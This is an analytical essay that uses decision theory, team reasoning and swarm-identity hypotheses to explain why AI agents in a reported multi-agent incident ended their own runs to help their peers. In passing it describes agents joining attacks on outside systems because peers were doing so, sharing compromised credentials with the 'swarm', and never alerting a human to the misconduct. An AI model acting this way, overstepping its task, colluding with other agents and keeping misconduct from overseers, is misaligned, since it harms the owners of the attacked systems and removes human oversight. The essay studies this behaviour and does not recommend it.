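An obedient agent acts on a bare order from a source it accepts, whereas a persuadable agent may ignore the order at first but give in after repeated appeals to its promise, its duty or the number of agents it could save. KAM1196A fits the description of a persuadable agent well, since it tried to postpone the experiment and then resolved to honour its promise after ARVO36861B pressed it. The duty note in Rehm's fishery experiment also shows that a single sentence can greatly increase a model's willingness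 to accept its own removal.

Group pressure could influence an agent even without an explicit appeal from its peers. One agent recognised that attacking outside systems was beyond the scope of its task, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Although this agent decided to join the attack rather than give up a run, its reasoning suggests that an agent could treat its peers' behaviour as a reason to do the same.

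Some agents resisted, however. When one proposed using a compromised email account to ask a dataset's owner for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), and the first agent dropped it. Agent 49903 had initially agreed to run its more ambitious experiment, according to Cotra on the Dwarkesh Podcast, but it backed out. The volunteers of July 9 pose the opposite problem, because nobody seems to have pressured them.

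A generally agreeable model should also have given weight to what OpenAI wanted. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, and none did. This might be because no human was taking part in the conversation. One agent asked itself whether it could notify someone and answered, "No user." Researchers could test this by adding a person to the board who asks the agents to stop. If the agents were merely agreeable, some should switch sides.

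The agents may instead have been imitating people. Before reinforcement learning, a language model learns to predict human writing, which includes many stories about soldiers, rescuers and loyal comrades. Cotra says this training gave the agents concepts such as sacrifice and the collective, while reinforcement learning taught them to pursue goals. An agent in a desperate group with a shared enemy might volunteer for a dangerous mission because characters in such stories often do.

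Imitation can explain why some agents volunteer without being pressed, and why they use dramatic language. "Permadeath", for example, is a term from video games in which a dead character can't return. But a model trained on human writing would probably use such words whatever caused its decision, so the word "sacrifice" in an agent's reasoning doesn't show that a story about sacrifice led to its choice.

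Commentators also use human stories to describe the incident. Gizmodo wrote that the behaviour of AI agents in a large group "starts to look eerily human". On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel compared the agents that left reporting programs behind to soldiers who try to escape so that the rest of their platoon can hear whether the enemy opens fire. The comparison makes the plan easy to understand, but Patel chose it after the event. Human writing also contains many deserters, informers and people who look after themselves, so a commentator could have found a story to fit an agent that refused to help or reported its peers.

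The imitation hypothesis is more informative if it specifies when agents will follow one story rather than another. Researchers could give the same choice to a version of the model from before reinforcement learning, describing the group as comrades in some runs and as unrelated contractors in others. If imitation is the main cause, the early version should already volunteer more often among comrades, even when the payoffs are identical.

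### Making the hidden goal predict something

Together, these explanations can account for every recorded decision. On these accounts, KAM1196A agreed because it was obedient, the July 9 volunteers were in the habit of sharing, and 49903 refused because it wanted to pass. But someone who picks the goal after seeing the decision could have explained the opposite decisions just as easily. They could have said that 49903 went ahead out of loyalty to the collective, or that KAM1196A was protecting its score by refusing.

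Several causes may well have contributed. Cotra thinks the agents combined tendencies that training had reinforced with a general ability to plan, since they can't have practised the whole operation in training. That is plausible, but a mixture of causes explains a decision only if we can also say which cause prevails in which circumstances.

A better approach is to state what each goal implies for cases that nobody has observed yet. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 chance of passing and can end its run. The table shows what it should do in three new situations if one goal is strong enough to outweigh that chance:

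| Main goal or tendency | A peer orders it to stop, but nobody would benefit | Many peers would pass, but nobody asks | All peers have finished, but the board would gain new access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping peers pass | Carries on | Ends its run | Carries on |
| Following instructions | Ends its run | Carries on | Carries on |
| Communicating | Carries on | Ends its run only if this sends a message | Ends its run only if this sends a message |
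| Making the group more capable | Carries on | Ends its run if the group gains knowledge or access | Ends its run |
| Giving in to persuasion | Carries on unless pressed | Carries on | Carries on |

The table has no row for imitation because its predictions depend on which story the agent thinks it is in. An agent trained on a shared reward could behave like one that wants to help its peers pass, so these tests would not distinguish between the two, though they would distinguish both from an obedient agent.

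Training records could provide further evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and, in more thorough investigations, to run ablation tests, in which developers remove part of the training data and see how the model's behaviour changes. A search alone can mislead investigators. For example, OpenAI looked back through earlier training after improving its monitors with what it had learned from the incident, so it was likely to find behaviour that resembled the incident. Finding precursors is weak evidence that they matter unless they are rarer in models that don't make such sacrifices.

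An ablation would be a stricter test of the explanations. If obedience learned as a subagent caused the sacrifices, a model trained without subagent tasks should refuse the recruiters far more often. If it ended its runs just as readily when they asked, the sacrifices would need another explanation, even if obedience had seemed to fit KAM1196A well.

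## Choosing as one of many copies, or as a member of a team

Explanations based on altruism, obedience or a habit of sharing assume that the agent values something besides its own score. Other theories still define the agent's utility as its own chance of passing, but change how it chooses based on that utility. Nearly all the July agents ran on the same model, so an agent deciding whether to end its run could see itself as choosing a rule for all its copies, or as doing its part in a team's plan.

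### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be asked

Consider again a rule that a random draw picks one agent to end its run for the rest. Each of n + 1 agents with the same chance p of passing has a 1/(n + 1) chance of losing p and an n/(n + 1) chance of gaining d, so the rule changes its expected score by

(nd − p)/(n + 1).

This is positive whenever nd is greater than p. If p is 0.6 and nd is 1, every agent's expected score rises from 0.6 to about 0.604. But the agent that loses the draw still gains 0.6 by backing out.

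An agent that thinks it has a chance s of being the one to go also gains from the rule only if s is below d/(p + d). This threshold is about 1.6% for an agent with p = 0.6 and a third for an agent with p = 0.02. The July recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, so an agent that knew its budget was nearly gone could expect a request. The rule was a bad deal for such an agent, unless it judged the rule as it would have before it knew its budget.

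In August 2026 Christopher King argued that this is a reasonable way to judge it. Some readers of the investigation had taken the sacrifices as a sign that the agents weren't individually rational. King replied that each agent would have expected to gain from joining a lottery that automatically made the losers follow through. He concluded that it was rational for the agents to be committed to following through even without a lottery, and that selfish goals were enough to explain what they did.

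King compared the agents' situation to a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. Paying now only costs you $100, but before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100). Some decision theorists conclude you should pay, because you should follow the policy that was best before you learned how the coin landed. Others accept that you would have done well to commit to paying before the toss, but say that if you didn't, you have no reason to pay now.

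The comparison is imperfect because the predictor rewards you for your own willingness to pay, while an agent on the board could read what other agents had learned by ending their runs whether or not it would have ended its own. If 100 agents are committed to the lottery and one isn't, the uncommitted agent gets the same help and never has to end its run. King's argument therefore works only if an agent's policy is linked to its peers' policies. Running on the same model might link them, since 101 agents that reason alike would all honour the draw or all back out.

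The agents could also have committed themselves by ordinary means. Before the draw, each could have installed a program to end its run if it was chosen, and a purely self-interested agent would have been glad to do so. Wijk and colleagues describe no such arrangement. The quoted passages from KAM1196A, EARLY[big] and the agent that accepted "permadeath" also don't mention what the agent would have gained if another had been chosen.

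### What training does to such a commitment

King first assumed that reinforcement learning would produce the commitment, because groups of agents that have it do better. The commenter jessicata replied that common forms of reinforcement learning converge to causal decision theory, the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects while treating others' choices as fixed. A self-interested agent that follows this rule backs out when it loses the draw. King accepted the objection, withdrew the claim that decision theory straightforwardly predicts the sacrifices, and said the sacrifices now seemed somewhat mysterious.

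*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) provides the mathematical support for jessicata's reply. It studies situations in which an agent's reward depends on its general tendencies as well as on what it does. The best known is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box or both that box and an open one that contains a small prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the closed box if it expected you to take only that box.

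In one version, the small prize is worth 5 and the large one 10, and the predictor knows how often the agent takes one box but not what it will do this time. If the agent takes one box with probability q, the predictor fills the closed box with probability q. Taking one box then earns 10q on average, and taking both earns 10q + 5. An agent that always takes one box gets 10 and an agent that always takes both gets 5, so always taking one box is better. But whenever the one-boxing agent tries taking both, it earns 5 more than usual. Training strengthens that choice and the predictor adjusts, until the agent always takes both boxes and gets only 5.

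Bell and colleagues proved that this happens generally with value-based learning, in which an agent estimates how much reward each action brings and increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate. If such an agent keeps trying every action and its policy settles, the final policy is "ratifiable", meaning that every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable only if it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use it. In the worked game, an agent rewarded only for its own pass should therefore learn to carry on, even if all its peers are copies.

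The proof doesn't cover policy-gradient methods, which are commonly used to train language models and directly make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. But its reasoning still applies to them in Newcomb's problem. All the attempts in one batch come from the same weights, so q is the same for all of them. The attempts that took both boxes therefore earned 5 more on average, and the update makes taking both boxes more likely.

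What agents learn to do also depends on what the predictor responds to. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that basic learning agents chose the action with the highest expected utility in both Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. Bell and colleagues note that if the predictor predicts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise in a way the predictor misses, the problem becomes an ordinary learning task. An ordinary learner can then discover that taking one box is followed by higher rewards. Two copies that always produced identical outputs would be in a similar position, but language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two copies with the same prompt can choose differently.

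A direct test on a language model matched jessicata's expectation. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes training Kimi K2.6 on 32 versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt told the model that the other player was another instance of itself reading the same prompt. In most versions, each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt, scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

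If the model cooperates 90% of the time, cooperators average 0.8 points and defectors 1.8, so training makes defection more common. Defectors also score higher at every other rate of cooperation, so by the end the copies are defecting against each other and their average score has fallen from 0.9 towards 0.

In one prompt, two market stalls could each hold or cut their prices. At the start of training, Kimi reasoned that its copy would reach the same conclusion and that it was in effect choosing for both, so it held its price. Training weakened this kind of reasoning, even outside the games. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory when asked which decision theory is correct. On a benchmark of 130 decision theory questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with evidential decision theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two moved the other way. (Under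 evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so it cooperates with a sufficiently similar copy.) When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, Kimi answered yes in none of 20 samples before training and in 18 of 20 afterwards.

The researchers designed this training to produce the effect with few resources. They say the pressure may be much weaker and noisier in more general multi-agent training, and they have no good estimate of its size in commercial model training. The pressure can also disappear or reverse. If the developer pools the copies' rewards, two cooperators together earn more than a cooperator and a defector, and training strengthens cooperation without changing how the model reasons about copies.

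Oesterheld (2019) analysed agents that maximise a score from an overseer who judges how good each action was, and found that in some situations the agent's behaviour depends on both its own decision theory and the overseer's. Suppose an AI grader reads a transcript in which an agent loses a draw and then refuses to make the sacrifice. If the grader thinks agents should honour such draws, it may give the agent a lower score. Training could then strengthen sacrifice even though the agent reasons causally about its reward.

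An agent also can't learn that backing out brings more reward if it never backs out. For agents that don't keep exploring, Bell and colleagues proved only that all the actions a settled policy takes must be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same action meets that condition, including always taking one box. If a model was always willing to honour a draw after its initial training on human text, reinforcement learning might not change that.

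Current models seem to start from a decision theory other than causal decision theory. The informal survey *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* found that the major language models all favoured taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The researchers who trained Kimi asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for the correct decision theory 100 times each, and got functional decision theory every time. An agent that follows this theory chooses as if it were setting the output of a procedure that all its copies run. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the July incident, though it ran only about 5% of the agents in the attack.

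If the July agents acted on such a theory, King's original argument would regain some of its force. But a model's answers to philosophical questions are weak evidence of how it acts. Its answers may reflect training data in which many online writers favour taking one box, or human raters who preferred answers that sounded cooperative. It might also treat a question about functional decision theory as a sign that the user favours the theory, and answer accordingly.

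King suggested a behavioural test. A stranger tells a group of agents that it will roll a die. On any roll but a six, the stranger will help the group if it predicts that the group would have done it a favour after a six. The stranger then rolls a six and asks for the favour. Agents that care about one another but reason causally gain nothing by agreeing, while agents that follow the policy that was best before the roll should agree. Helpful agents might do a favour for any stranger who asks, so researchers would need to make the same request without the die as a control. They would also have to convince the agents that the stranger could predict them.

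### Superrationality and the value of similarity

Kimi's early reasoning about the market stalls is an example of what Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality in 1983. He argued that players who know they are all perfectly rational should expect one another to reach the same answer to the same problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, this leaves mutual cooperation and mutual defection as the only possible outcomes, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. A superrational player expects the other to choose as it does, just as two competent people working out the same sum separately expect to get the same answer. It doesn't think that its cooperation causes the other player's, and it defects against anyone who doesn't reason in the same way.

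Players don't have to match perfectly for cooperation to pay. Suppose an agent believes that the other player will make the same choice with probability r. With the usual payoffs (T for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector), the agent expects more from cooperating if

rR + (1 − r)S > rP + (1 − r)T.

Rearranging gives

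r > (T − S) / (T − S + R − P).

This threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. Heighn (2022) describes a version in which twins who reason identically sit in separate rooms. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Cooperation pays if r is above |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier prisoner's dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.71 |
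| Most of Kimi's training games | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 0.75 |
| Twins in separate rooms | $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0 | 0.5005 |

People's choices shift in the direction this formula predicts. In an experiment by the psychologist Ilan Fischer, students cooperated 47% of the time when led to see their opponent as similar to themselves and 29% of the time when led to see the opponent as different.

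For copies of a language model, r depends on how much the agent already knows about itself. If it knows that its model cooperates in exactly 60% of runs, its own choice gives it no further evidence about its twin's, and evidential decision theory recommends defecting. If it considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, then making either choice raises its estimate that its twin will choose the same from one-half to two-thirds. An r of two-thirds is too low for either of the first two games but more than enough for the twins. The July agents had also read different messages and had different budgets, so their choices would have matched less often than those of copies with identical prompts.

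Similarity could explain why a self-interested agent takes a risk for the group. Suppose 101 agents each have a 0.6 chance of passing, and each can run an experiment that has a 5% chance of ruining its own run and adds 0.001 to the chance of every other agent. Considering only the effects of its own act, an agent loses 0.03 or slightly more by experimenting. But if it expects each peer to make the same choice with probability r, it should experiment when

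0.95 × (0.6 + 0.1r) > 0.6 + 0.1 × (1 − r),

which is true if r is above two-thirds. Taking the risk is then good news about how many others are taking it.

The same reasoning doesn't work if the sacrifice is certain. An agent that ends its run scores 0, whatever its copies do. If it carries on, it may have to conclude that its copies will too and that it will get no help, but it still has its 0.6 chance. A self-interested agent that has lost the draw should therefore carry on under evidential reasoning, just as it should under causal reasoning. To end its run as the draw requires, it has to decide as though it didn't know who had lost, like the person who pays in the counterfactual mugging. Assuming that agents decide this way goes much further than assuming that copies tend to think alike.

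Superrational agents also need some way to take different roles, because they would all fail if they all ended their runs. Hofstadter's solution was for them all to choose the same probability of acting, rather than the same act. If 20 people win a prize only when exactly one of them sends a telegram, each should send one with a probability of 1 in 20. In the worked game, suppose all agents are at p = 0.6 and one sacrifice reveals everything useful. The best shared probability of ending a run is then about 1 in 200, which raises each agent's expected score from 0.6 to only about 0.601. This gain is less than a quarter of the gain from a proper draw, because about 60% of the time no agent ends its run.

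With a message board, agents can see who has volunteered, so they don't have to guess. They can also follow a better rule than a random draw, such as sending the agent with the smallest budget. But the agent that such a rule selects has the same reason to break it as the loser of a random draw.

### Telling models that they are playing themselves

If language models reasoned superrationally, they should cooperate more when they think their opponents are copies of themselves. Long and Teplica (2025) tested this in *The AI in the Mirror* with a 20-round public goods game. In each round, two players received 10 points each and could put any number of them into a pool, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Each point contributed returned 0.8 to each player, so a player lost 0.2 for each point it put in and gained 0.8 for each point its partner put in. With so small a loss, even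 a weak link between the two players' choices would make contributing worthwhile.

Long and Teplica told the models either that they were playing another AI agent or that they were playing themselves. In their first study the second statement was a lie, since GPT-4o was really playing Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3-235B. They also instructed the models to prioritise their own payoff, to prioritise collective welfare, or neither. The table shows how much the average contribution per round changed when both models had the same instruction and believed they were playing themselves:

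| Model | Both selfish | No stated goal | Both collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.98 | +0.51 | −2.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.25 | +0.47 | −0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.96 | +0.19 | −1.10 |
| Qwen3-235B | +2.64 | +0.11 | −2.83 |

Superrationality predicts the results in the first column. A selfish player has no reason to contribute to a stranger's pool in the last round, but it can gain by contributing if its copy will do the same. For every model except Llama 4, gaps of two to three points already appeared in the first round, before the players had any history to respond to.

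The last column doesn't fit, because a player that wants the best result for the group should contribute everything with either kind of partner, and believing that its partner is a copy gives it no reason to hold back. Long and Teplica suggest that knowing their own abilities made the models wary of defection. Since the changes went in opposite directions, a simpler possibility is that mentioning the model's own name weakened the effect of whatever instruction it had.

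The prompts may have caused some of the change. They repeated the opponent's name in every round, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes treated this as a hint, once writing that it had received its seventh reminder. In the second study, Long and Teplica reworded the instructions, dropped the reminders and stopped asking for reasons. When both models had the same instruction, the average differences were then at most about 0.6 points and went in both directions.

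In a third study, four real copies of the same model played each game. Under the collective instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when it knew it was playing copies of itself. Under the selfish instruction, this knowledge didn't significantly change Claude's contributions, while Qwen3 contributed up to 2.5 points more and Llama 4 contributed less. GPT-4o showed no significant change under any instruction. A consistent superrational player would have contributed more, particularly under the selfish instruction. The models' explanations don't show whether they reasoned superrationally, because they seldom mentioned playing themselves, beyond occasional remarks that both players had similar reasoning abilities.

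The study shows that a model's belief about who it is playing can change how much it cooperates, as Cassel and colleagues also found with labels for model families. The study doesn't show that the models worked out that their choices would match. To test that, researchers could vary how similar the copies' prompts are while keeping the name the same. A superrational agent should cooperate less with a copy that has different instructions, while an agent that just likes its own name should cooperate as much as before.

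### What should we do?

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach explained cooperation differently, through team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what the others will do?" It finds the combination of actions that is best for the team and does its own part. It only has to believe that the others belong to the same team, not that they are copies or that its choice is evidence of theirs.

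In the worked game, a team that wants as many passes as possible does best if the agent at p = 0.02 ends its run while the others carry on. A team reasoner in that position ends its run because that is its part in the plan. The plan can give members different roles from the start, whereas superrational agents can take different roles only by randomising or by following a rule that treats them differently.

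So far, a team reasoner behaves like an altruist that values every pass equally. The two differ when agents have to coordinate. Suppose two agents must each choose between two methods of exchanging data, A and B. Each gets a utility of 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently.

| | Second agent chooses A | Second agent chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent chooses A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
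| **First agent chooses B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Individual reasoning doesn't establish that both agents should choose A, though that answer seems obvious. A self-interested agent should choose A if it thinks the other has more than a one-in-three chance of choosing A, and B if it thinks the chance is lower. Both choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. Each agent's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects it to do, and the payoffs don't end this regress.

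Making the agents altruistic doesn't help. If each gives the other's payoff full weight, the payoffs in the table become 4, 2 and 0. The cut-off is still one in three, and both choosing B is still an equilibrium, because an altruist that expects its partner to choose B would hurt both of them by choosing A. A team reasoner compares the four combinations and chooses A because the team does best when both agents choose A.

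Training doesn't guarantee the better outcome either. Bell and colleagues use this game as an example and find three ratifiable policies for an agent playing against its own policy: always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A a third of the time. Agents that start with B could therefore keep choosing it, even with a pooled reward.

Bacharach also considered teams in which only some of the players reason as a team. The team reasoners should then choose the plan that is best given that others may not follow it. Suppose an experiment needs two agents, each with a 0.6 chance of passing, to end their runs together. If both do, their peers gain three passes. If only one does, it fails for nothing. Let ω be the chance that each of the two reasons as a team member, independently of the other, and suppose that an agent which doesn't will carry on. A rule that team reasoners should go produces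 3 passes with probability ω² and costs 0.6 for each agent that goes, so it benefits the group if

3ω² − 1.2ω > 0, or ω > 0.4.

The rule gains 1.35 passes on average at ω = 0.9 and loses 0.12 at ω = 0.2. At ω = 0.2, a team reasoner that understands its situation should carry on, although it is as loyal to the team as it is at ω = 0.9.

This version could explain some hesitation, because an agent committed to the group might still delay a sacrifice if it doubted that the others would do their part, such as recording or using the results. Recruiters could then succeed by reassuring it about the rest of the team, without making it care more about its peers. The help URI23816B received with its reporting program would have been good evidence that the others were doing their part.

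Sceptics object that team reasoning only redescribes a utility function that counts the whole group's payoffs. If an agent picks the plan with the most passes, one can just as well say that it wants the most passes. Defenders of the theory reply with the game with A and B. Even if both agents have the group's total payoff as their utility function, and each maximises it given what it expects of the other, they may still end up at B. The utility function determines how good each outcome is, and team reasoning adds a way to choose among outcomes when individual reasoning leaves the choice open.

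The reply is sound, but it limits what the theory can explain about self-sacrifice. An individual reasoner could also reach A by assuming, for example, that people usually expect each other to pick the better equilibrium. More importantly, each agent's sacrifice in the worked game helps its peers by a known amount whatever the others do, so an altruist who puts full weight on its peers' passes makes the same choice as a team reasoner. Researchers can't use the July cases to distinguish the two, because most have this structure, with one recruit asked to run one experiment. They could use a joint experiment, especially if they led each agent to expect that its partner would probably hold back unless the partner saw the two of them as a team.

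One result suggests that rewarding a group doesn't reliably teach agents to reason as a team. The stag hunt that Zarov and colleagues used has the same structure as the choice between A and B, with a safe option added. A team reasoner who trusted the others to do the same would hunt the stag. But fewer agents did so as training on collective rewards continued, and the agents talked more about the risk that too few others would join. They sounded like individuals guessing what the others would do, or like Bacharach's team reasoners losing confidence in one another.

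### Identifying with the swarm

Team reasoning begins when an agent thinks of itself as part of a "we", and Bacharach thought that this depends on how a situation is framed. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* makes a related proposal about the July agents, some of which called their group a "swarm". One that had gained access to a system planned on "Exposing creds [login credentials] to swarm". The essay suggests that such words may have changed how the agents saw themselves, and that agents which saw themselves as members of a swarm became more willing to take on tasks from others, imitate them and put the group first.

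The proposal rests on experiments in *The Artificial Self*, by Douglas and colleagues, on what language models take themselves to be. A model can identify with a single running instance, its weights, its character or its whole model family. Talking to the model can easily change which of these it identifies with, and this affects how it behaves. On the board, an agent that wrote as a member of a swarm would have made its readers more likely to do the same. Their posts would then have influenced others, so the identity could have spread without any one agent promoting it.

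An agent that fully identified with the group would treat the group's total as its own score. It would end its run whenever nd was greater than p, as a team reasoner or a complete altruist would, but it wouldn't see itself as giving anything up. The lack of genetic difference between copies of one model didn't make kin selection apply to them, and it doesn't determine whether an agent sees itself as the group or as one copy, though it might make identifying with the group seem natural.

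The published reasoning doesn't fit well with full identification. EARLY[big] worried that sacrificing would help the team but "forfeits our chance?", and an agent that saw itself as the swarm would have had no separate chance to forfeit. KAM1196A weighed its own remaining budget against the benefit to others. Both seem to have thought of themselves as individuals with some attachment to a group. Their frequent use of "we" and "our" doesn't show how they saw themselves, because the agents often used these words for themselves alone.

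Models' statements about themselves in other studies also count against the idea that they readily identify with a group. In *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, models rated a collective identity below even a deliberately incoherent character. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* mentions a finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified more with particular instances of itself than with all its instances together. But these results concern other models in quiet settings, and the proposal is that a busy message board can change a model's usual preference.

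Coordinated behaviour alone wouldn't support the proposal. An ant colony acts as a unit although its ants probably have no concept of the colony, as a comment on *Can we train ML systems that clearly manifest a collective identity?* points out. Agents could likewise divide up work, copy each other's programs and obey recruiters without thinking of themselves as a swarm. They could also have cooperated because they expected favours in return, as a reader of the swarm essay suggested, although that can't explain an agent's last act.

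The essay lists evidence to look for in the transcripts: how often agents used the word "swarm", whether their language became more collective over time, whether agents that used such language deferred more to the group, and whether words such as "swarm" and "collective" were associated with different behaviour. The order of events would be especially informative. If agents began to write as members of a swarm before anyone asked them to sacrifice, and later agreed more often than others with the same budget and the same belief about the scorer, identity would be a plausible cause. If the language appeared only after they had agreed, it was more likely a justification.

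Even the right order wouldn't rule out a common cause. Agents that read more of the board would have picked up more of its vocabulary, but also met more recruiters and learned more about what an experiment could achieve. To separate these influences, researchers could give copies of a model the same choice and the same facts, but describe the others in some runs as "other agents" and in others as the swarm the model belongs to. If the second description made the model accept a larger loss for the same benefit, its sense of membership might be responsible.

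The researchers would still have to check that the word "swarm" didn't act as an instruction to put the group first, since a single sentence about duty had a very large effect in Rehm's fishery. They could test this by telling some copies that they belonged to the swarm but that only their own score mattered. A copy that had only been following an implied instruction should then keep its run. If a copy had come to see the swarm as itself, however, it might be unclear to it whether "own score" meant the copy's score or the swarm's.

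## What behaviour can reveal about an agent's payoffs

Each explanation so far uses an agent's values or reasoning to predict when it would end its run. Investigators start with the fact that an agent ended its run, or agreed to, and want to find out what it was maximising.

### Can an agent fail to maximise its payoff?

Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want from what they choose, which relies on people being consistent. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes one consistency rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available. If someone's choices from every possible set of options obey this rule, we can describe them with a utility function, which gives each option a number so that the person always picks the available option with the highest one.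 The rule doesn't require selfishness, and Gintis (2005) points out that modern decision theory and game theory assume nothing beyond consistent preferences.

An agent that breaks the rule isn't maximising any utility function over those options. But whether it breaks the rule depends on how we describe the options. In an example of Sen's, a guest leaves the last apple on the table but would take one if there were several. This looks inconsistent if the options are "apple" and "no apple", but it makes sense if the guest doesn't want to seem greedy, because taking the last apple is then a different option from taking one of many. An agent might also end its run when a coordinator asks it to but not when a stranger does, even if the consequences are the same. The inconsistency disappears if we include who asked in the description of each option.

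If we can redescribe an agent's options after seeing its choices, we can make any behaviour count as payoff maximisation. For example, we could assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent did at each moment and 0 to everything else. Even an agent that chose at random would then be a perfect maximiser. We would learn nothing about the agent from the claim that it maximised its payoff, because the claim could never be false. Sen criticised this kind of "definitional egoism" in *Rational fools*, and *Rational != Self-interested* (2014) warns that the argument that everyone is selfish becomes circular if selfishness just means maximising utility and everyone always maximises utility.

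Lehtinen (2011) argues in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* that defining payoffs by choices is conceptually impossible in games. One difficulty is that each player chooses only its own move, while the outcome also depends on what others do. A player that likes mutual cooperation best might still defect because it expects the other player to defect, so its defection doesn't reveal which outcome it prefers.

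In *Has Game Theory Been Refuted?*, Guala (2005) rejects the view that game theory can fit any choice if we keep refining the players' preferences. One way to make a claim about payoffs that evidence could refute is to fix the payoffs beforehand. For example, an agent that deliberately ends its run when it knows it has a 0.6 chance of passing would refute the hypothesis that agents maximise their own expected score.

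The other is to fit a utility function to some choices and use it to predict new ones. Suppose an agent's peers would gain one pass in total if it ended its run, and it does so at p = 0.02 but carries on at p = 0.6. If it puts a fixed weight w on each peer's pass, w must be between 0.02 and 0.6. Now suppose p = 0.3. If its peers would gain 30 passes, the break-even weight is 0.01, so we predict that it will end its run. If they would gain 0.4 passes, the break-even weight is 0.75, so we predict that it will carry on. If either prediction is wrong, no fixed weight fits all its choices.

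Even a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong. The agent may not have a fixed weight, it may have doubted that its peers would gain 30 passes, or it may have compared the options badly.

### Why many goals fit the same behaviour

Computer scientists face the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. The set always has many members, because every behaviour is optimal if all rewards are zero, and doubling all the rewards never changes which behaviour is best.

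Collecting more data of the same kind may not help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterises how much ambiguity about a reward function remains even with unlimited data. For instance, a reward function might give an agent 1 point for opening a file and subtract 1 point for closing it. If the agent always has to close the file before it finishes, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the two rewards cancel. The agent then behaves as it would without them, so nobody could learn from its behaviour whether they exist.

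This ambiguity is harmless when all the remaining candidates agree about what we want to know. Skalse and colleagues express this as a condition on two functions, f and g. The function f gives the data that a reward function would produce, and g gives the answer we need. The data are sufficient if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for any two reward functions R₁ and R₂. In the worked game, suppose we have seen only that an agent at p = 0.02 ended its run, and want to know what it would do at p = 0.6. An agent with a w of 0.1 and an agent with a w of 1 would both have produced this observation, but the first would carry on at 0.6 and the second would end its run. The data are therefore insufficient. We don't need to know whether the agent's utility for a pass is 1 or 1,000, however, because multiplying all its utilities by the same number changes neither choice.

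Varying the situation can remove some of the ambiguity. In 2021 Cao, Cohen and Szpruch studied agents that have an incentive to keep their choices somewhat random. How often such an agent picks each option shows how much it prefers one to another. They showed that we can recover the reward function if we see the agent act on the same rewards in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount factors, but a single incident meets neither condition.

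### Separating goals from mistakes

These methods assume that we know how the agent turns its goals into choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function and a "planner", the process that turns the reward function into behaviour, including any biases and errors. They showed that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

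The agent that ends its run at 0.02 and carries on at 0.6 is a small example. All these descriptions fit it perfectly:

| How the agent chooses | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Picks its best option | Its own pass, and each peer's pass at a tenth of the weight |
| Picks its best option, but treats a 2% chance as zero and obeys requests when indifferent | Only its own pass |
| Picks its best option | To do exactly what it did in each case |
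| Picks its worst option | To avoid doing what it did in each case |
| Does the same thing whatever it wants | Nothing |

The last three are versions of what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. They seem absurd, but we can't exclude them by preferring the description that the shortest computer program can produce, because they are among the simplest by that measure. Once a program reproduces the agent's behaviour, it takes very little extra code to add that the agent wants to behave that way. Reversing both the goal and the planner also takes very little. An agent that wants its peers to pass and chooses well is therefore about as simple to describe as one that wants them to fail and always picks its worst option.

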